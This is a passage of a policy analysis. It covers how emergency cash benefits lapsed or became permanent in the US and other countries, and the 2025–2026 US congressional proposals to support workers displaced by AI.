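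A permanent base was not enough on its own. The child credit and the health credits each had one, and both returned to the older rules when their expansions expired. They cost more than the surviving benefits, at about $100 billion and $35 billion a year. Residue is cheap partly by definition, since the word means a smaller change, but the summer food benefit suggests why size matters to legislators. At $2.5 billion a year, it could fit into a spending bill that Congress had to pass anyway, and members of both parties could support it.

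The way each emergency benefit was set to end also seems to have mattered. Budget estimators assumed that the Medicaid rule and the food allotments would continue until the health emergency ended, so Congress could stop them early and spend the savings. They assumed that the child credit and the health credits would stop on their fixed end dates, so ending them saved nothing and even a small extension counted as new spending. Once those dates had passed, advocates for a smaller permanent version had no savings to offer in exchange. This difference may owe as much to timing and luck as to design, since nobody tied benefits to the emergency declaration to gain leverage in later negotiations.

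The higher food stamp amounts did not depend on a trade, because Congress had ordered the review before the pandemic and permanent law already allowed the department to act. An official with standing authority can turn a temporary increase into a lasting one when Congress would probably not have voted for it, although Congress can later restrict that authority, as it did in 2025.

The surviving federal benefits also pay for food or medical care, while the unrestricted cash for parents without earnings ended. Manchin's reported worry that parents would spend the money on drugs suggests one reason, since a grocery card is harder to use that way. But a benefit's form seems to matter less than its cost and end date, since Congress let the health credits expire even though they could only pay for insurance.

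## Emergency transfers in other countries, 1997 to 2026

Like Congress, most other governments let most of their pandemic cash benefits lapse. In a World Bank review, *Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times*, Gentilini (2022) counted 1,023 cash transfer measures in 203 countries in 2020 and 2021. These measures reached 1.36 billion people, about one in six worldwide.

The average program lasted 4.5 months. Governments extended 16 percent of the programs with available data, by an average of 6.3 months. In an earlier count, nine months into the pandemic, World Bank researchers found that governments had extended only 7 percent and that 30 percent of programs were one-off payments. The share extended would probably be somewhat higher in a count made today. Extending a program also falls far short of making it permanent. In February 2022, only about a fifth of all social protection measures with available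 data, including job programs and insurance, were still active.

These figures give every program equal weight, so a small benefit in Jersey counts as much as one that supported a third of Brazil's population. Across 80 low- and middle-income countries, Gentilini found no correlation between how long severe lockdown rules lasted and how long cash programs lasted.

Brazil, South Africa, Argentina and Spain are among the exceptions. These cases help explain why a program lasts, but they cannot show how often programs last, because they are famous for having lasted.

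### Brazil and the 2022 election

Before the pandemic, Brazil had a permanent cash program for poor families, Bolsa Família, and a national registry of low-income households. In April 2020 Congress created Auxílio Emergencial (emergency aid), mainly for informal workers and others without a steady wage. The government had first proposed R$200 a month, and Congress raised it to R$600. Officials enrolled people from the registry automatically, and everyone else applied through a phone app. Nine months of the program cost as much as nine years of Bolsa Família, according to FGV, a Brazilian university and research institute.

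| Period | Program | Monthly payment | Recipients (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to August 2020 | Auxílio Emergencial | R$600, or R$1,200 for single mothers | 68 million people |
| September to December 2020 | Auxílio Emergencial | R$300, or R$600 for single mothers | Fewer, under tighter rules |
| January to March 2021 | Bolsa Família only | R$190 on average | 14 million families |
| April to October 2021 | Auxílio Emergencial | R$150 to R$375 | 39 million families |
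| Late 2021 to July 2022 | Auxílio Brasil | At least R$400 | 18 million families |
| August to December 2022 | Auxílio Brasil | At least R$600 | 21 million families |
| November 2026 | Bolsa Família | At least R$691 | 19.1 million families |

The emergency aid lapsed for three months, returned at less than half its original value, and ended for good in October 2021. President Jair Bolsonaro then replaced Bolsa Família, which voters associated with his rival Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, with a larger program called Auxílio Brasil. In April 2021 the Supreme Court had ordered the government to start paying the extremely poor a basic income promised by a 2004 law. That December Congress added a right to a basic family income to the constitution. The same amendment made room in the budget by postponing payment of some court-ordered debts.

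Brazil was due to hold an election in October 2022. Brazilian law restricts new benefits in an election year unless there is an emergency, so in July Congress amended the constitution again to declare one and raised the payment from R$400 to R$600 until December (Brandão 2022). However, Bolsonaro's budget for 2023 was based on a payment of R$405, according to The Brazilian Report, a news site. During the campaign, both candidates promised to keep the payment at R$600.

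The larger payment does not seem to have won Bolsonaro many votes. Days before the vote, the political analysis site Latinoamérica 21 reported that polls showed little or no effect, and that Lula led by almost 30 points among voters with incomes of up to two minimum wages. In focus groups described in *A percepção do Auxílio Brasil entre os beneficiários* (Patriota, 2023), recipients liked the increase, but many regarded it as a right that should continue whoever won, and they did not see Bolsonaro as committed to the poor. These views would explain the polls, but focus groups cannot show how common they were.

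Lula won by less than two percentage points. Before he took office, his team asked Congress for another constitutional amendment, which lifted the spending cap so that the R$600 payments could continue. In 2023 Congress made R$600 the minimum payment in a new Bolsa Família, with R$150 more for each child under seven. *Bolsa Família chega a R$ 1.339 em novembro* (Malagolini, 2026) reports a 15 percent rise in 2026, also an election year. The average payment reached R$783.63 in November (*Beneficiários com NIS de final 3 a 0 recebem Bolsa Família*, Agência Brasil, 2026), and the program now costs about R$15 billion a month (*Caixa começa a pagar parcela do Bolsa Família de novembro*, Agência Brasil, 2026). Its budget for all of 2018 was R$35 billion (*Transferência de renda cresce e pobreza também*, Valor, 2022).

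The election therefore mattered because it made cutting the benefit politically risky for both candidates. The incumbent raised a temporary payment shortly before the vote, his opponent could not safely offer less, and the winner took office having promised to maintain it.

The Brazilian case was a conversion for poor families in the registry, for whom the emergency led to a permanent increase in income. The program lapsed for more than 20 million households that had received emergency aid in 2021 but got nothing from Auxílio Brasil. Many of them depended on informal work and earned slightly too much to count as poor.

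### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa already paid grants to poor children, older people and people with disabilities, but it had no permanent grant for poor adults aged 18 to 59. Official unemployment was about 29 percent before the pandemic. An official committee had recommended a basic income grant in 2002, and campaigners had argued for one ever since.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020. The government made 68.2 million monthly payments in the first year, worth R23.9 billion, according to the Helen Suzman Foundation's *The Social Relief of Distress*. That is about 5.7 million recipients a month. After two short extensions, the government let the grant end in April 2021, when the worst of the pandemic seemed to be over.

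In July 2021, more than 300 people died in riots and looting after former president Jacob Zuma was jailed. President Ramaphosa reinstated the grant on July 25. Devereux (2021), in *Has basic income finally arrived in South Africa?*, saw the looting partly as an outburst by people the system left out, and judged the president's decision "probably politically irreversible." The government has extended the grant six times since, so he has been right so far.

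The unrest was most likely the deciding event, because the government had already shown that it was willing to let the grant lapse. The grant had relied on disaster powers that ended with the state of disaster in April 2022, and the minister moved it into regulations under the Social Assistance Act, the permanent law that governs the other grants. The regulations have no end date, but payments stop if the Treasury leaves the grant out of a yearly budget.

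The April 2022 regulations also cut the income limit from R595 a month to R350. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April, according to the North Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The Black Sash, a human rights organization, sued, and the government agreed in a settlement to raise the limit to R624, where it has stayed since. The only increase in the grant itself, from R350 to R370, took effect in April 2024, the month before a general election.

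#### The court case

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants then challenged the rules as a whole. Section 27 of the constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, and requires the state to realize that right progressively within its available resources. The applicants argued that officials were using online-only applications, outdated databases and automated bank checks to keep the number of recipients within the budget. The bank checks counted any deposit as income, including a one-off gift from a relative. Winchester (2025) explains in *Where social and economic justice meet* that the government accepted that 18.3 million people might qualify, but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

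The Treasury answered that the tax base was small, that borrowing was only deferred taxation, and that a larger grant would take money from other services. It also argued that the grant was temporary and that this justified stricter rules than those for other grants.

In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the applicants on these points. He reasoned that once the grant came under the Social Assistance Act, it had the same legal status as the other grants and was therefore permanent. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, stop counting irregular payments as income, and draw up a plan to raise both the grant and the income limit.

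The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. The Treasury's counsel said the applicants' demands would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. The applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that these figures were for the most expensive possible versions, and that the R20 increase in 2024 had cost less than 1 percent of the grants budget (GroundUp). The Treasury later estimated that the grant would cost R74 billion a year if the ruling stands, about double the present cost. That would pay for about 16.7 million people at R370 a month.

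As of December 2026 the judges have not ruled. The Department of Social Development has finished a policy for permanent income support, but the Treasury "insisted" that the policy wait for the judgment, according to Damons. The department hopes to take the policy to Cabinet for final approval by the end of March 2027. If the judges reject the regulations, officials will have to revise the policy because they designed it around the grant's current rules.

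The litigation has helped recipients and delayed the grant's conversion into a permanent program. The 2022 settlement raised the income limit, and the threat of further court orders makes abolishing the grant harder to defend. But the case also gives a reluctant Treasury a reason to postpone a permanent program, which would cost more if the applicants win. No court has yet had to decide whether the government may stop funding the grant.

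### South Korea and Argentina after financial crises

Both countries converted emergency relief into permanent law after a financial crash, without a pandemic.

South Korea took an international bailout in December 1997, and unemployment rose from under 3 percent to nearly 9 percent by early 1999. The existing poverty law gave living allowances only to people who could not work, so the government added temporary help for poor adults who could. A coalition of civic groups campaigned for a permanent right to a minimum income, and President Kim Dae-jung backed it in the summer of 1999. The National Assembly passed the National Basic Livelihood Security Act that August. The crisis had prompted the law, but payments began in October 2000, after unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent.

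Argentina's economy collapsed at the end of 2001, and the government defaulted on its debts. By May 2002 unemployment exceeded 21 percent. The government created Plan Jefes y Jefas de Hogar Desocupados, which paid unemployed heads of household with children 150 pesos a month, three-quarters of the minimum wage, and required about 20 hours of work or training a week. Almost 2 million people were receiving it by early 2003. The government paid for it partly with taxes on exports, which a steep devaluation had made very profitable, and partly with a World Bank loan.

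The first decree covered only 2002, and the government then extended the program year by year under an emergency law. It closed the program to new applicants in May 2002 and never raised the 150-peso payment. By late 2009, prices and wages had risen so much that the payment was worth about a tenth of the minimum wage. Many recipients had found jobs, and the government had moved others to a program for mothers or to a training benefit. Without a replacement, the program would have lapsed slowly, with no final vote.

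The replacement came in October 2009, when President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner created the Asignación Universal por Hijo, a child allowance of 180 pesos a month for the children of unemployed and low-paid informal workers. Employees with registered jobs already received family allowances, so the new benefit extended an existing right to the families it had left out. The government held back 20 percent of the money each year until parents showed that their children had attended school and been vaccinated. The allowance reached about 3.5 million children within months.

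Two recent events made the decree possible. Fernández de Kirchner's party had lost the June 2009 congressional elections, and opposition parties were promoting their own child allowance bills. The government had also nationalized the private pension funds in 2008, which gave the social security agency a large pool of assets and income. Because an emergency decree stays in force unless both houses of Congress reject it, the allowance would continue by default from the first day.

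In December 2001, days before the collapse, a coalition of unions and civic groups gathered about 3 million votes in an unofficial referendum for an unemployment benefit and a universal child allowance. The crisis plan met part of the first demand, and the 2009 decree met much of the second.

The child allowance could count as a new program because, unlike Plan Jefes y Jefas, it paid for children and did not require parents to work. But it served many of the same families, and officials designed it as a replacement. It has since survived several changes of ruling party. Javier Milei, who became president in December 2023 and cut public spending drastically, doubled the allowance within weeks of taking office.

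### Spain's two permanent programs

Spain created one of its pandemic benefits with no end date. The government introduced the Ingreso Mínimo Vital (minimum living income) by decree-law in May 2020, guaranteeing about €462 a month to a single adult and up to €1,015 to a large family. The Socialist party and its left-wing partner Podemos had agreed on a minimum income when they formed a coalition in December 2019. Spain's regions ran their own schemes, which varied widely and missed many poor households.

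A Spanish decree-law lapses unless the lower house approves it within 30 days. The house approved the benefit's decree in June 2020 without a single vote against, although the governing parties were well short of a majority. Few members wanted to oppose help for the poor during a lockdown, and the vote made the benefit permanent. Supporters of the larger American child credit later accepted a single year of it.

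Spain's government had promised that the program would reach 850,000 households, but by the end of 2020 it had approved only about 160,000 of more than a million applications. The country's independent fiscal authority has repeatedly estimated that more than half of eligible households do not claim the benefit. More than 700,000 households now receive it, but the program's permanent legal status did little for the people whose applications failed in the first year.

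Spain's furlough scheme took longer to become permanent. Employment law already let companies suspend workers in a crisis. In March 2020 the government relaxed the rules, waived much of the employers' social security cost, and opened the benefit to workers with too few contributions to qualify. Workers received 70 percent of their previous pay, up to a ceiling. The number of people on furlough peaked at about 3.5 million in spring 2020. The government renewed the special terms every few months until March 2022, usually after negotiating with unions and employers.

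A labor law reform in December 2021 created a standing version, the RED Mechanism. The lower house approved the reform in February 2022 by 175 votes to 174, because an opposition member voted for it by mistake. The mechanism has one form for general downturns, which lasts up to a year, and another for sectors that need to retrain workers, which the government can extend to two years. The cabinet decides when to activate it, whereas the American Extended Benefits program depends on a statistic.

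The reform was also a condition for Spain's share of the European Union's recovery fund, so the government had a strong financial reason to finish it.

### Lapses in Britain, Canada and Australia

In March 2020 the British government raised Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work, by £20 a week for a year. It later extended the increase once, by six months. In January 2021 the House of Commons voted 278 to 0 for a non-binding opposition motion to keep the increase, with Conservative members abstaining. Six former Conservative welfare ministers also asked the government to make it permanent. No vote was needed to end the increase, which expired in October 2021, when nearly 6 million people were claiming Universal Credit.

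Three weeks later the government reduced the rate at which Universal Credit falls as earnings rise, from 63 to 55 pence in the pound. The uplift had cost about £6 billion a year and the lower rate cost about £2 billion, so in a sense about a third of the spending continued. But only people with jobs gained. A single renter without children needed take-home pay of £250 a week to make up the lost £20 a week, and someone without work lost £1,040 a year.

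British courts did not extend the £20 to claimants on older benefits. In 2022 the High Court rejected their argument that excluding them was discriminatory. South African judges could apply a written right to social assistance, while the British judges had to decide only whether ministers could justify the difference in treatment.

The Canada Emergency Response Benefit paid C$2,000 every four weeks to people who had lost their income, including the self-employed. Almost 9 million people received it between March and early October 2020, in a country of 38 million. Parliament had allowed 16 weeks of payments, and the government extended this to 28. Most recipients then moved to regular employment insurance, which had temporarily easier rules, or to the new Canada Recovery Benefit, which paid C$500 a week.

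The recovery benefit fell to C$300 for new claimants in July 2021 and ended on October 23, a month after the Liberal government won an early election it had called for September 20. Its replacement, which paid C$300 a week to workers in places under lockdown, expired in May 2022. Ministers had promised to modernize employment insurance and cover the self-employed, but no such reform followed.

Australia's Coronavirus Supplement roughly doubled the main unemployment payment, which had hardly risen beyond inflation for more than two decades. The government withdrew it in steps:

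| From | Basic payment, single adult, per fortnight | Supplement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | A$565.70 | A$550 | A$1,115.70 |
| September 2020 | A$565.70 | A$250 | A$815.70 |
| January 2021 | A$565.70 | A$150 | A$715.70 |
| April 2021 | A$620.80 | None | A$620.80 |

The last row includes a permanent increase of A$50, about an eleventh of the original supplement. Welfare groups and some business leaders had campaigned for a higher rate for years. The pandemic increased support for their campaign, partly because many first-time claimants learned how low the payment was. Reducing the supplement in steps probably also helped the government, because recipients lost A$150 instead of A$550 when it ended, and most of that loss came at the same time as the permanent increase.

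### Germany's short-time work benefit

Germany can respond to a crisis without creating a temporary program because its wage-support benefit, Kurzarbeitergeld, is part of permanent law. When a company cuts hours instead of jobs, the public employment agency pays its workers 60 percent of the net pay they lose, or 67 percent if they have children. The benefit normally lasts up to 12 months, and the government can extend it to 24 by decree and relax the conditions for employers.

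If a company halves the hours of a childless worker who normally takes home €2,400 a month, net pay might fall to €1,200. The benefit replaces 60 percent of the lost pay, or €720, which leaves the worker with 80 percent of normal income. In May 2020 Parliament temporarily raised the rate for workers who had lost at least half their pay, to 70 percent after three months and 80 percent after six. From the seventh month, the same worker received €960, which brought total income to 90 percent of normal.

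The number of workers on Germany's short-time work benefit reached about 1.4 million in 2009 and 6 million in April 2020. The higher rates ended in June 2022 and the easier access rules a year later, while the basic benefit continued. When German industry weakened again, the government issued a decree that again allowed workers to receive the benefit for up to 24 months, starting in January 2025.

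Because a contribution funds the benefit, the employment agency had built up a reserve of about €26 billion before the pandemic, which it used up before needing federal money. The renewal fights were much smaller than those in the United States, since a failure to renew would have returned workers to the 60 percent rate rather than left them with nothing. The benefit keeps people attached to an employer that expects to need them again, so it offers little to a worker whose job is gone.

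The temporary increases do not seem to have changed what Germans wanted from the state. Gentilini cites a survey study in which support for unemployment insurance and family benefits rose early in the pandemic and returned to its earlier level within a year. Higgs expected a crisis to change people's view of government permanently, and this is evidence against that part of his theory, at least in Germany.

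### Comparing the countries

The table lists five differences that might explain why some programs lasted. The unemployment rates are approximate and date from just before each crisis.

| Country | Unemployment | Registry or records | Nearest national election | Constitutional right | Room to borrow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 11% | National registry of the poor | October 2022, two months after the increase | Yes, after a 2021 ruling and amendment | Limited by a spending cap | Conversion for the registered poor |
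| South Africa | 29% | Records of other grants only | May 2024, during the renewals | Yes, and courts enforce it | Limited | Renewal |
| Argentina | 18% | None in 2002 | June 2009, four months before the child allowance | No direct role | None in 2002, pension assets in 2009 | Conversion through a successor |
| Spain | 14% | Regional schemes only | November 2019, six months before the law | No direct role | High debt but cheap loans | Permanent from the start |
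| Britain | 4% | Existing benefit claims | December 2019, then 2024 | No | Ample | Lapse, with residue for workers |
| Canada | 6% | Tax records | September 2021, a month before the end | No | Ample | Lapse |
| Australia | 5% | Existing benefit claims | May 2022, a year after the end | No | Ample | Lapse, with residue |

Seven countries are too few to separate the effects of five causes, especially when the causes occur together. The four countries with high unemployment before the crisis also had less room to borrow, and the three with low unemployment already had national benefits for people out of work. South Korea complicates the comparison further because it had very low unemployment before 1997 and still wrote its relief into law.

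Among the seven cases, mass structural unemployment, meaning joblessness that persists in good years, most clearly separates the programs that lasted from those that lapsed. This is plausibly because the need for aid then continues after the crisis. In Canada most recipients could expect to return to work, so the need for the program shrank on its own. In South Africa the pandemic drew attention to unemployment that would outlast it, and whenever the program was due to end, millions of people stood to lose support with no better prospects than before. British relief between the wars followed the same pattern as South Africa's.

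Whether a program fills a gap in the existing system may matter as much. The South African, South Korean and Argentine programs supported working-age adults who were otherwise entitled to little or no state support. When the British and Australian supplements ended, recipients still had a basic benefit, however low. But filling a gap is not enough to save a program, since Pandemic Unemployment Assistance in the United States and Canada's emergency benefit each filled one and still ended.

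Britain, Canada and Australia could borrow more easily than the other countries but ended their programs sooner, so fiscal room did not determine which programs survived. It did affect how much recipients got. The South African grant is worth less than half the official food poverty line, and Argentina's crisis payment lost most of its value to inflation. Poorer governments seem to have kept their programs partly by letting them become cheaper to run.

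Registries of the poor helped governments pay people quickly, and Brazil used its registry to decide who would keep receiving payments. But a program could survive without one, as South Africa's did after the government built its system from online applications during the pandemic.

The evidence on elections is strongest in Brazil, where candidates' promises and later amendments are on record. Argentina's government acted soon after losing an election, and Canada's ended its benefit soon after winning one, which fits the idea that politicians prefer not to cut just before a vote. But the British and Australian governments ended their benefits when no election was near, and the South African government renewed its grant in both election and non-election years. Elections probably affect the timing and size of a benefit more than whether it exists.

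Constitutional rights had a clear effect on access in one country, South Africa, where judges have protected recipients from stricter rules. Even there, the government reinstated the grant in 2021, before any of the rulings on its permanence. In Brazil, the Supreme Court's order came before the larger program, but the government would probably have created something similar anyway to win votes.

A sixth difference, not shown in the table, is whether a similar program had political support before the crisis. According to research on African cities that Gentilini cites, the pandemic strengthened coalitions for reform only where they already existed. The lasting programs outside Africa fit that finding. Each country had a law, a coalition agreement or an organized campaign for something similar before the crisis, while Canada's emergency benefit was improvised. An earlier campaign did not guarantee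 success, though. Australian welfare groups kept only A$50 of the A$550, and the larger American child credit lapsed.

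## Proposals for workers displaced by AI, 2025 to 2026

Most of the relief programs that lasted in other countries were backed by a law or campaign that predated the crisis. In 2025 and 2026, while unemployment was low, members of the US Congress wrote about a dozen bills on AI displacement, the loss of jobs or hiring because AI systems do the work.

The unemployment rate fell to 4 percent in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The eight benefit extensions before the pandemic all began with unemployment at 5.7 percent or more. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000. The labor force also shrank, by 178,000, which helps explain how unemployment could fall without job growth. Employers had added an average of 71,000 jobs a month over the year.

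Economists have several explanations for slow hiring that do not involve AI. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment steady. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* points to high interest rates and inflation. The largest losses in November were in transportation and warehousing and in government, which are not obvious places to look for AI's effects, though one month's figures are weak evidence.

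The best-known evidence that AI has reduced hiring is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. The records came from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. The comparison allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but it is hard to rule out that technology companies stopped hiring junior workers because they had hired heavily during the pandemic.

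Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the labor market as a whole. The mix of occupations was changing only a little faster than during earlier waves of new technology. Both findings could be true, because workers in their early twenties in a few exposed occupations are a small part of the labor force. AI systems have also improved a lot since then, so neither study can show what is happening at the end of 2026. In October, Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that there had been no major displacement so far and that AI-related job cuts were mostly in technology.

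### Four bills that would pay for income or jobs

| Proposal | Who would benefit | What they would get | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden, October 2026) | Unemployed workers, including many outside regular insurance | At least 26 weeks of benefits, up to 52 when unemployment is high, and income during retraining for people displaced by AI | States and the federal government, with a proposed tax on data centers |
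| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly, September 2026) | Unemployed workers, trainees and small businesses | At least 75 percent of past wages for 26 weeks, and grants | Large technology companies |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Jacobs, Casar and Foushee, August 2026) | People who need work | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care | Major AI companies |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders, June 2026) | The public | Dividends and public services | AI companies, in shares |

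Unlike the usual temporary extensions, Wyden's benefit floors have a start date but no end date, and Kelly and Sanders would each set up a fund to make payments over many years.

### What the Wyden draft would change

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released his proposal on October 23, 2026. Three other Democrats, Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren, are cosponsors. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls the bill draft legislation, and the text has a blank where the bill number would go, although press reports described it as introduced.

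Most of the U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* would apply to anyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. It would set new minimum standards for state unemployment programs, and employers in a state that refused to meet them could lose their federal tax credit. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, more than twice the 12 weeks that Florida and North Carolina offered new claimants in early 2022.

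The weekly benefit would be 75 percent of average weekly pay in the worker's best recent quarter, up to the state's ceiling. The ceiling itself could not be lower than two-thirds of the state's average wage. Take an invented state with an average wage of $1,200 a week, which now replaces half of wages up to $600:

| Previous weekly pay | Benefit now | Benefit under the draft | Share of pay under the draft |
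|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $300 | $450 | 75% |
| $1,200 | $600 | $800 | 67% |
| $2,400 | $600 | $800 | 33% |

The worker in the last row earns about $125,000 a year, which is not unusual for a software developer. If AI displaces many well-paid office workers, the ceiling will matter more to them than the 75 percent.

A less noticed change in the draft would make states count a claimant's most recent completed quarter of earnings, which some now ignore. This would help people who have just started working. In a state that ignores that quarter, someone who started a first job in April and lost it in early October would have earnings counted for April to June but not July to September, and would not qualify if the state requires earnings in two quarters.

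States would have until January 1, 2028, to comply, so a worker laid off before then might gain nothing.

The draft would also make the federal government pay the full cost of Extended Benefits and rewrite the program's triggers. Blake reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. Reaching that rate from 4 percent would take another 7 to 8 million unemployed people in a labor force of about 170 million. If AI put 3 million more people out of work and they all kept looking, the rate would reach about 5.8 percent, far below 8.5 percent. Anyone who stopped looking would not be counted as unemployed, as the November figures illustrate.

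The draft also includes a jobseeker's allowance, which would support people whom regular unemployment insurance leaves out, including gig workers. The National Employment Law Project, which endorsed the draft, described the version in an earlier bill as covering recent graduates and parents returning to work (NELP). That coverage could make the allowance the most relevant provision if AI mainly causes companies to stop hiring beginners, because someone who never got a first job has no wages to insure.

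The other part is Transition Wages, which would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. It is the only cash benefit in the draft that depends on why the job disappeared. Blake cites one report that it would add as many as 26 weeks of support and another that income support could last up to two years. A pilot program would help with tuition.

Wyden released a separate tax package on the same day. It would remove several tax breaks for building data centers and impose an excise tax on data center operators to fund help for workers. However, states fund regular benefits by taxing employers, so much of the cost of the 75 percent floor would presumably fall on employers in states with low benefits.

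### The earlier drafts

Wyden has been working on this bill for more than five years, mostly with Bennet:

| Version | Form | Who held power | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | Draft | Democrats held the presidency and both houses | About 6% |
| October 2023 | Bill | Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, Republicans the House | About 4% |
| July 2025 | Bill | Republicans held all three | About 4% |
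| October 2026 | Draft | Republicans held all three | About 4% |

The first three versions of the bill responded to the pandemic. Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) argues that the emergency programs of 2020 helped people but "did nothing to fix the underlying problems" in the system. The 2026 draft has a new name and a new argument, but much of it is the same bill. Fourteen consecutive sections, from the rules on past earnings to emergency benefits, have the same headings and order as in the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). The main additions are Transition Wages, the tuition pilot, a section on what counts as suitable work, and a change in how unemployment benefits affect the Earned Income Tax Credit.

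According to the Senate Finance Committee (2023), the 2023 bill would have paid for benefits replacing 100 percent of wages during major disasters or public health emergencies. A wave of layoffs caused by AI would be neither, so this older idea fits AI poorly. If the 2026 draft keeps those conditions, displaced workers would get only the ordinary floor unless Congress voted for more.

None of the earlier versions came close to passing. Congress.wiki shows no progress on the 2025 bill after the day Wyden introduced it. Party control explains the later failures but not the first, since Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress in the spring of 2021. They spent heavily on temporary benefits that year but did not change the permanent system.

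Part of the reason may be that Congress needs to send money within weeks in a slump, and states take much longer to program new benefit formulas. By the time they could do so, unemployment has usually fallen and the reform looks less urgent. The drafts may still matter in the next crisis, because legislators in a hurry tend to reuse existing text, as Congress did when it based Pandemic Unemployment Assistance on the rules for disaster aid.

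### Making AI companies pay

A bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would create an AI Horizon Fund with money from three new taxes, on digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Congress would advance $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The money would raise unemployment benefits, support small businesses, and help people move into work that relies on "human judgment, trust, physical presence." A council with members from labor and higher education would oversee the fund.

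Kelly's office had no immediate estimate of what the taxes would raise, but the cost of better benefits is easier to gauge. At the 2025 caseload and average check, regular benefits cost about $46 billion a year. If a 75 percent floor raised the average check by half, benefits would cost about $23 billion more a year with no increase in unemployment. The $30 billion advance would cover that added cost for little more than a year, before any grants. If claims doubled, it would cover the added cost of the larger checks for less than eight months.

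The bill's supporters include the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers and Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The bill had no Senate cosponsors when Kelly introduced it.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee propose an excise tax on major AI companies that would fund jobs instead of benefits. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would rise automatically if unemployment climbed. The U.S. House's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tax the use of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, and set up a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Like Extended Benefits, the bill uses the unemployment rate as a trigger, but for a tax. Revenue would therefore grow when more people needed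 work, unless a slump in employment also cut spending on AI.

### Dividends and public ownership

Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public a stake in AI companies. Any AI company with at least $200 million in annual receipts would pay a one-time tax in stock, giving the government 50 percent of its equity. A company that paid with new shares would have to double its share count, which would halve existing owners' stakes. The fund holding the stock would pay dividends to the public and help pay for health care, education and housing.

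Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would also create a new regulatory regime for the technology industry. The size of the promised payment is a problem too, because paying $1,000 a month to about 340 million people would cost roughly $4 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value annually would need to hold about $100 trillion to cover that. Sanders's own *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* puts the combined holdings of 100 major sovereign wealth funds worldwide at just over $15 trillion. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which the summary offers as a model, holds over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 for all of 2025.

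Some AI executives have proposed similar but milder measures. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and taxing private land at the same rate. He estimated that this could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming that AI sharply increased the value of companies and land. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a list of policy ideas for different degrees of disruption. It listed taxes on tokens and help modeled on trade assistance for moderate disruption, and a national fund with stakes in AI for the fastest disruption.

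These plans would pay everyone, whether or not AI had harmed them, so they are not emergency transfers. They would also pay out slowly at first, because a fund that owns shares receives income only when companies pay dividends or the fund sells stock. Someone laid off in the first year would need another source of support.

### Bills to measure the problem

The bills with support from both parties are mostly about collecting information. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review by the AI policy research organization GovAI, counted six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on work. One is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Josh Hawley, which would require companies and federal agencies to share data on how AI affects their workforces. Urwin (2025), in *Is AI Actually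 Killing Jobs?*, noted that the act could conflict with President Trump's support for the AI industry.

A bipartisan bill from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would start a pilot project to collect data on the occupations AI affects most (FedScoop). In the House, a Republican and a Democrat released a 269-page draft in June 2026 that would override state AI laws. It would also change how employers handle layoffs and increase federal monitoring of AI's effects on jobs, according to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, an analysis for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

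Google has endorsed several of the bipartisan workforce bills. In *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*, Wall says the company wants to ground the debate in data. That aim is reasonable, and it costs Google much less than Kelly's taxes would.

None of these bills would pay displaced workers, but a program like Transition Wages might not function without them. Such a program would have to determine whether AI caused a particular layoff, and similar questions made trade assistance slow and erratic. A company that reports cutting 200 jobs because of AI provides evidence for its workers' claims, but it may also face bad publicity, so many companies would have a reason to name another cause.

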